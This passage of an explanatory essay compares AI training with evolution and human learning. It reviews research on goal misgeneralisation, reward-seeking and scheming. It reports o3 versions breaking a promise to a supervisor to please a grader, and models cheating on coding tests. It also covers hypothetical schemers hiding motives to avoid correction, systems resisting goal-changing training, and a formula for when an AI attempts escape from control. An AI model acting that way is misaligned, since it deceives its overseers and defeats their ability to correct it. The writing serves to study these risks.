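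A version of the problem also arises in learning within a lifetime, because reward trains the brain but people don't generally make reward their goal. In shard theory's example, a baby comes to want juice rather than reward. Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would produce a lot of reward.

So a learner need not want its own training signal. This could be good if the learner instead comes to want what its trainers intended, but it may not. A child whose parents reward her for telling the truth may learn to value honesty, or she may learn to avoid getting caught.

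### A designer who goes away for 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that human learning is the closer match to AI training. He compares the genome to the code that developers write, learning during a lifetime to the training run, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search over a few settings in the code. But he doesn't think this removes the worry, and he explains why with a story about a demigod named Ev.

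In a thought experiment, a designer named Ev tries to create humans with high fitness a hundred thousand years ago. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food that increases with hunger. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave much as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter, explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house, and take drugs to alter the hunger and attention she gave them.

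Nobody in Ev's test groups wanted fitness either, but that mattered much less then. Unlike evolution, Ev designs a learner deliberately, as AI developers do, so Pope's complaint that evolution works in two very unequal stages doesn't apply to her.

Most of what surprises Ev comes from changes people made themselves. Byrnes describes a cycle in which people produce ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those they keep. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. He thinks Pope explains how people pass ideas on but neglects how they judge them. Each round creates options that nobody's drives had faced before, and Byrnes expects the same from an AI that can run the cycle alone.

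In January 2025 he thought no public model could do this to any significant degree. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics, where computers can check proofs. His concern extends to subjects such as law, philosophy and military strategy, which have no such check.

He also sees a trend in human inventions toward satisfying old drives more directly, as ice cream, video games and fentanyl do, even though many individuals avoid them.

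The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite, that good motives should carry over to new situations further than abilities do. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. For example, nearly everyone is against making an extremely deadly virus, though almost nobody knows how to make one. An AI that had learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things no one yet knows how to do.

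Byrnes replies that this works if the AI is already firmly motivated by those preferences, but that it may not stay motivated by them if it keeps changing its own ideas and options. Much depends on supervision, since Ev was absent for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems, test them and inspect their weights. Byrnes still leans towards pessimism, because an AI that does its own research is useful partly for sparing people from having to follow every step.

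The story assumes a designer who specifies very little. A commenter on the review points out that Ev gave people a few crude desires, while developers train language models on millions of anecdotes, court judgments and works of philosophy, and in some cases on written rules of conduct. Byrnes answers that nobody has yet seen how well this training would hold up under the kind of change he has in mind. Both points seem right. Developers start with a large advantage over Ev, but it is greatest in situations that people have already written about.

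### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI, disputed the argument's starting point in 2023. He holds that selection favours particular traits, that the favoured traits change with circumstances, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. For example, peppered moths in England were mostly pale until industrial soot made dark wings better camouflage, and they became mostly pale again after the air got cleaner.

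He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose one gene affects colour, each moth has two copies of it, and the breeder starts with 100 moths:

| Copies of the gene | Moths | Moths the breeder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Two pale | 36 | 36 |
| One pale, one dark | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

The moths start with 120 copies of the pale version of the gene and 80 of the dark version. Those that breed carry 108 pale copies and 52 dark ones. If each of those copies leaves 50 in the next generation, that generation will have 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. An original pale copy therefore leaves 45 copies on average (5,400 ÷ 120) and a dark one 32.5 (2,600 ÷ 80). These averages are the fitness of each version, but the breeder chose pale moths without thinking about fitness.

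Sotala argues that selection favoured a desire for sex, a wish for children and a readiness to care for them, and that people still have all three. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. A couple today who stop at two children may be weighing children against other things much as their ancestors did. If so, human motives have survived a very large change of surroundings fairly well. AI motives might survive such changes even better, because developers can keep rewarding the same thing as the surroundings change.

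Byrnes agrees that people still like sweet tastes and sex, but replies that they also do and want many things that a designer could not have predicted from those drives.

It is also hard to decide which trait selection favoured. A liking for ripe fruit, a liking for sweetness and a liking for energy would have led our ancestors to much the same meals, but only the liking for sweetness fits the fact that people now drink diet cola. Motives will always seem to have survived a change in environment if we choose the description afterwards, for example by saying that selection favoured a liking for sweetness all along. Developers can't choose the description afterwards, because they decide in advance what they want. If they try to reward honesty and get a system that seeks approval, they still don't have the system they wanted, even if they learn that their scores had favoured approval.

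Soares had already conceded part of Sotala's point in 2022. He accepted that evolution cannot want anything, so there is no fact about whether it "wanted" people to have descendants or to copy their DNA. He thought this made the comparison more worrying, because a powerful AI might find human wishes equally unclear, and might not care about them even where they were clear.

### Human numbers as a measure of success

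Cannell judges evolution by the size of the human population, which reveals little about what people want. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also argues from archaeology. If growing intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find traces of earlier intelligent species that had died out, such as the ruins of dinosaur cities, but there are none. Cannell accepts that we could not be here if our own line had failed, so our survival proves little. The lack of ruins also proves little, since it may only mean that no other species became that intelligent.

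His stronger point is that evolution works on whole populations. Many individuals can fail to reproduce without endangering the species, and if the wish for children became too weak, the genes of those who still had it would spread. He thinks Soares is criticising one part of a design while ignoring how well the whole design performs.

This kind of correction does happen, but it takes many generations and many failures. Developers could rely on something similar for AI only if each failure were small enough to recover from, and Soares and Yudkowsky worry about one that would be too large.

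Soares also distinguishes caring about one's children from caring about fitness. Most parents would still love a child who swapped her DNA for another material. Hardly anyone would agree to die so that something made from their atoms could spread their genes as widely as possible. Byrnes uses a similar example to question whether the species counts as a success at all. If people replaced their DNA with something more resistant to cancer, Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on what she had wanted. Either wish would have led her to design the same ancient humans.

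### The three processes compared

The main differences are these:

| | Evolution | Human learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is, and so reward circuits and ways of learning | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| How often | Once a generation | At least twice a second, on Pope's cautious estimate | Typically every few seconds or faster during training |
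| Signal | Differences in reproduction | Prediction errors and reward | Prediction errors on text, then scores that developers choose |
| Does the learner have a concept of the target? | Not until recently | Often of the thing that earns reward, rarely of the signal | Often, since language models meet words such as "honesty" early |
| Does correction continue after surroundings change? | Yes, over generations | Yes, through inherited reward circuits | Only if developers keep checking and retraining |

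AI training clearly resembles human learning more than evolution, because human learning and AI training both make many small changes to a single learner. They are less alike in where the training signal comes from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies goals and rewards. In AI training, developers supply these, and they can change the rewards if they dislike the results, which no parent can do with a child's hardwired rewards.

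The last row is less reassuring. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), Pope's view is that current training resembles "a single, continuous lifetime". But developers commonly release a model with fixed weights, and it then meets new situations without learning from them as a person would. Pope is right that ancestral and modern people were separate training runs, so human history is a poor example of training in one environment followed by use in another. Many AI systems, however, are trained and used in that way. Developers can retrain a model that goes wrong, but only after somebody notices the problem.

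If evolution were the better analogy for AI training, we should expect a trained system to have several drives, each tied to something that correlated with high scores during training, and none aimed at what its developers intended. New options would then reveal these drives, much as the contraceptive pill and artificial sweeteners did in people.

If human learning is the better guide, we should expect an AI system to want things it already had concepts of when it was rewarded. Some of these wants would depend on context, as in shard theory. Others could become lasting goals, like Andrew Wiles's wish to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A person who expects a drug to change what she cares about has a reason to avoid it. A system that planned well might similarly resist training that would change its goals, which would be desirable only if those goals were good.

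Whether AI training is more like evolution or human learning, the resulting system could have both heuristics and goals. The two comparisons differ on whether training can give the system the goal its trainers intended. Natural selection could not make people want fitness, because they had no thought of fitness for it to strengthen. In AI training, a reward for honesty can strengthen a thought about honesty, as juice strengthened the baby's thought of the pouch behind her. But if the model was thinking about what the rater would like to hear, the reward will strengthen that thought instead.

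### Good behaviour on the inputs that matter

Carlsmith makes a similar point about concepts, but warns that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. He finds it quite plausible that AI motives will be strange, but asks how much this matters if people only need a system that follows instructions safely in the situations it actually meets. When he wrote this, he was about to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he said he was speaking only for himself.

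He thinks the pessimists tend to assume that an AI's motives must be exactly right. He accepts this for a system left to run the whole future without correction, because small errors grow when a powerful agent pursues a goal to the extreme. But recognising something is easier than producing its most extreme version. A network can classify cats in a slightly inhuman way and still label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly, even though the image it rates most cat-like might look very odd to us. Similarly, gull chicks' response to red patches worked well enough in the nest, although the object they pecked most was a striped rod.

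Carlsmith thinks refusing to do harm is more like recognising a cat than creating the perfect one. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference need not be dangerous, since two people who both value honesty may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and still be equally trustworthy with money.

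Because such a motive applies to actions, someone who refuses on principle to lie will not tell a lie today to prevent five tomorrow. They therefore have no reason to seek power to reduce lying in the world.

Whether a system tries to escape human control depends, in Carlsmith's account, on four features of its motives and on the options it has. One simple way to combine them is

value of trying = p × A − (1 − p) × F − I

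where p is the chance of success, A is how much the system wants what power would bring, F is how much it minds a failed attempt, and I is its aversion to acting in that way at all. It tries only if this value is higher than S, its satisfaction with the best option that people allow. Let A be 100, F 50, I 20 and S 30:

| Chance of success | Value of trying | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 − 5 − 20 = 65 | Yes |
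| 0.5 | 50 − 25 − 20 = 5 | No |

The motives are the same in both rows. A system with one strange and open-ended drive might therefore behave well as long as people limit what it could get away with. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume success would be so easy that almost any ambition would be enough. That assumption is more plausible for a superintelligence than for the less capable systems he hopes will help with safety research.

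A hospital depends on a similar arrangement. Our trainee surgeon doesn't need to want what the managers want, as long as she operates carefully and doesn't take the morphine, which the hospital also keeps locked up.

Rules and locks can fail, though, when a planner badly wants what they block. The man who pays for software to block pornography may later find another device, and an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people using only true statements. Carlsmith discusses this problem at length, along with the difficulty of giving a rule the right weight. The system breaks the rule when the stakes are high if the weight is too low, and may become so cautious about breaking it that it is useless if the weight is too high. He is also very worried about a system that behaves well in tests only to win people's trust, because its record would look just like a safe system's.

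Yudkowsky and Soares answer the claim that only certain inputs matter by predicting that a superintelligent AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but not inevitable, because developers could increase a system's abilities only while it had no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level, and keep checking a random sample of its real work. The dangerous situations might then look much like the ones it trained on.

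He has found a real gap in the argument from evolution, because strange motives do not by themselves imply catastrophic behaviour. He has not shown that developers can do all this, and he says relying on strange drives in powerful systems would be extremely scary even if it might work.

People coped worst with products that satisfied an old drive unusually directly, such as cigarettes and soft, energy-dense food. The most worrying inputs for an AI may likewise be situations that offer a short cut to whatever its training rewarded, such as access to the program that calculates its score.

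## How trained AI systems behave outside their training conditions

Researchers can test some of these predictions directly by training a system in one set of conditions and observing it in another. They can also repeat the training with a single difference, which is impossible with a person's childhood.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent could still play the game well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

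Counting how often an agent gets the coin may not show whether it was pursuing the coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) later repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, presumably because the coin often lay on its route. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

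The agent had learned to reach the end as a proxy for reaching the coin. The two always happened together during training, so the rewards were the same for either goal.

The agent would run past the coin whether it had only a set of responses, such as jumping at a gap and otherwise moving right, or represented the wall at the end of the level as an outcome and worked out how to get there. The result therefore does not show which kind of agent it was. A level where the only route to the wall began with a long detour to the left would distinguish the two better, for the same reason that a blocked route is informative with people.

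Behaviour alone may not show whether a system plans. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes simulated foragers that had no built-in planner but developed a form of planning as they learned from reward. The researchers could detect it only with tools borrowed from neuroscience.

Slightly more varied training corrected the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the resulting agent went for coins wherever they were. During this training, an agent that always ran to the wall would sometimes have missed the coin and so received less reward than one that went for the coin.

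### Consistent preferences in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each agent first learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second, such as a black diamond. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

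Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so they might have behaved erratically. Instead, Brown and Young could give each object a score for each agent and predict choices with

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An object that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of their comparisons. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

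A network that simply stored an attraction to each shape and colour would be just as consistent, because its scores would be response strengths, like the H of a heuristic bundle. An economist might take such consistency as a sign that each agent had one set of preferences, but it can be explained without assuming that the agent represents having reached a cross.

Other results suggest a bundle of heuristics even more strongly. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Attractions from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could substantially change an agent's final preferences. In these small networks, training on more features also led agents to pursue more kinds of object.

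### Which motives training would strengthen

Language models are far more capable than maze agents, and they have learned from their training text what tests, graders and rewards are. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider what motivations such systems might develop. They ask which of the patterns that influence a network's actions from within would lead to behaviour that training then strengthens.

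One example is a system that writes computer code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes, plus a score from another model that judges the answer. To assess a possible motive, we work out what a system with that motive would do during training, and how much that would increase the motive's influence on later behaviour.

A system motivated to write correct code does well by this standard, but not as well as possible, because some of the tests will contain mistakes and a system that also games those tests gets a higher score. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could do better. The last column of the table describes an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it accepts.

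| Motive | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | It is what the system is after | Accepts |
| A distant goal, such as power in the long run | A system that scores well keeps its influence | Declines, to avoid correction |
| A mixture of narrower drives | Each drive suits some of the training tasks | Depends on the drives |

They call a system with such a distant goal a schemer, and they call the mixture an "optimal kludge". The mixture is close to a bundle of heuristics, and some of its parts may operate only in certain contexts, as shards do. They mention an experimental model from Anthropic that cared about cheating on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

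When a system with a mixture of motives meets a new kind of task for which it has no suitable drive, but can work out what would score well, reward will strengthen its general motive to score well. If this happens often enough, the general motive should become stronger relative to the narrow ones. But if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, one drive for each may be enough to earn nearly the highest possible reward.

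Selection is only part of Mallen and Shlegeris's model. A system begins with tendencies learned from human writing, and using a ready-made heuristic is quicker than reasoning about reward. Training also can't strengthen behaviour the system never tries, a limit that *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) emphasises. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without discovering some forms of cheating that would have raised their scores. Developers then test the trained system and may retrain it, which removes unwanted motives they can detect but could favour a schemer that hides its motives well.

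The model is more useful for listing possible motives than for choosing between them. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that any behaviour can count as a collection of motives if a motive can be as small as "put this word here". Economists face the same problem when they fit a utility function after the fact. The order of training is a more serious difficulty. If what a system learns at each stage depends heavily on what it has already learned, the motive that would score best at the end of training may not be the one the system acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris concede this too, and the maze experiments show that order can matter even for an agent choosing between a cross and a diamond.

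### What o3 did when its beliefs about the grader changed

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment that comes close to the tests of goal pursuit used on people. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will get a high score from the grader, the automatic process that evaluates its answers. Ordinary behaviour can't show which of these the model is doing when the answer its users and developers want is also the one that scores highest.

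The researchers used four versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. None had received safety training. In one trial, they asked a version from late in the run for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

A single prompt like this is poor evidence, because a capable model may treat it as a trick. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on either party's preferences.

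The conflict between the parties matters. In earlier attempts with only one party, models tended to assume that the others agreed. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to that style. With two parties in direct conflict, the measure is

grader gap = rate of using a style when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't − rate when their preferences are reversed.

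A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the other party's. Højmark and colleagues first tested trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap grew from the early versions of the model to the late ones, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the growth was not simply a result of later versions absorbing documents better.

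They then set finishing a task against honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its work. The documents taught each version either that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
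|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version. More training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well, rather than simply making it less honest. A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

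This test closely resembles outcome devaluation. The documents changed what the model believed an action would lead to, without rewarding the new behaviour, and the late version changed its behaviour accordingly. If it had been following a stored response to coding tasks, it would have continued as before. By this test, training had moved o3 towards goal pursuit, and the goal was the grader's approval rather than what its developers wanted.

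But the test does not show what kind of goal the model had. It cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to something else. A model following a learned rule such as "find out what the grader likes and do that" would also pass. Such a rule requires a concept of the grader and some reasoning about the particular case, so it is much more sophisticated than a gull chick's peck.

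Evidence from a newer model's internal representations makes it harder to dismiss talk of a grader as a figure of speech. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers weakened its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. No comparable finding settled what the CoinRun agent was pursuing.

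Cheating is weak evidence that a model has a general aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that a model could learn to mark every difficult test as one to skip without ever thinking about reward. The researchers applied their measure to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated. In one family of models, the average grader gap for a simple choice of coding style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. In the other, it rose from 2 to 15. The two cheating models evidently differed a great deal in how general their motives were.

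The main result comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. The researchers acknowledge that further training on documents may also have changed the models in ways they did not check.

### Why variety might favour general strategies

A trainee surgeon who always has the same two examiners could pass by memorising answers to their favourite questions. With fifty examiners, she would do better to learn surgery, or to learn how to work out what any examiner wants to hear. Either skill would also work with examiners she has never met, which memorised answers would not.

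*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* (2026) that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

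Some simple arithmetic, which is not the essay's own, shows why this might happen. Let a system attempt T tasks spread evenly over N environments. In a small fraction p of them it uses a general strategy, and in the rest it uses a trick that works only in that environment. If all of them succeed, and each success strengthens whatever produced it by one unit, then

general strategy: p × T

each trick: (1 − p) × T ÷ N.

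With 10,000 tasks and a general strategy that the system tries 1% of the time, the totals are:

| Environments | General strategy | Each trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 990 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.9 |

The general strategy moves ahead at about 100 environments. If the system tried that strategy only 0.1% of the time, it would take about 1,000 environments. *Physics of RL* found a similar trade-off in a more careful toy model, where enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it started out very rare.

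The arithmetic assumes that a success in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others, that the tricks do not carry over at all, and that both approaches work equally well. Each of these assumptions will be somewhat wrong in real training.

Current training looks very varied if measured by the number of environments, which Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts at about a million for large training runs. But many of these environments may differ only in detail. If developers score most of them by running automatic tests, a few drives related to tests could be enough for a great many. The number of different scoring methods may therefore matter more than the number of tasks.

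Varied training helped the CoinRun agent but may have harmed o3, and the reward explains the difference. The game rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, so moving the coin around exposed any other target the agent had learned to pursue. When a grader makes mistakes, varied tasks can expose a tendency to write long answers or use certain phrases, but not a tendency to seek the grader's approval, because training rewards approval every time. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more kinds of task would remove reward-seeking. Better graders might, and so might rewarding honest conduct in many settings, since honesty is also a general strategy.

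### Models that did not become reward-seekers

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect seen in o3 did not appear.

This was one person's project on a training course, and its result counts against any claim that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers. But the method is delicate. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could mean only that the documents did not work. Without knowing how varied o3's training was, it is also hard to say whether variety explains the difference.

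For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 ways to cheat, and found it harder than expected to get models to learn cheating through reinforcement. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models did so much more readily when the group trained them on examples. If that is right, the arithmetic's assumption about transfer holds for GPT-OSS and largely fails for Qwen 3. The same variety of problems could then produce a general tendency to cheat in GPT-OSS models and a collection of separate tricks in Qwen 3 models.

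Current models seem to fall between a bundle of heuristics and the pursuit of goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes their unintended efforts to score well as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like the pursuit of high scores in general.

A better test of variety would train copies of one model on the same number of tasks, drawn from ten environments for some copies and from thousands for others. Applying the contrastive documents to each copy would show whether the grader gap grew with the number of environments. Repeating the test with a few scoring methods and then with many would show which kind of variety matters.

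### Variety in human lives

If the hypothesis about variety is right, whether a learner ends up with narrow heuristics or general aims depends partly on its history. This fits the human cases fairly well. For our ancestors, sweetness almost always meant energy, just as the end of the level always meant a coin, so there was no selection pressure for anything more discerning than a liking for sweetness. But the ways of getting food varied with the season, the place and the company, so an ability to plan would have worked across conditions that no fixed set of responses could have handled.

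Something similar may happen within one lifetime. A child learns that money and other people's good opinion are useful in almost every setting, and many adults come to want both for their own sake, even when neither will get them anything else. Her route to school, by contrast, stays the same for years, and she learns it as a habit.

The comparison is loose, because evolution and childhood differ in many ways besides variety, and nobody has measured how varied either was. But it suggests that AI systems trained on very different tasks with similar graders might, like people, become flexible about means while their ends stay tied to whatever was constant in their training. For many of these systems, that would be the way developers calculate the score.
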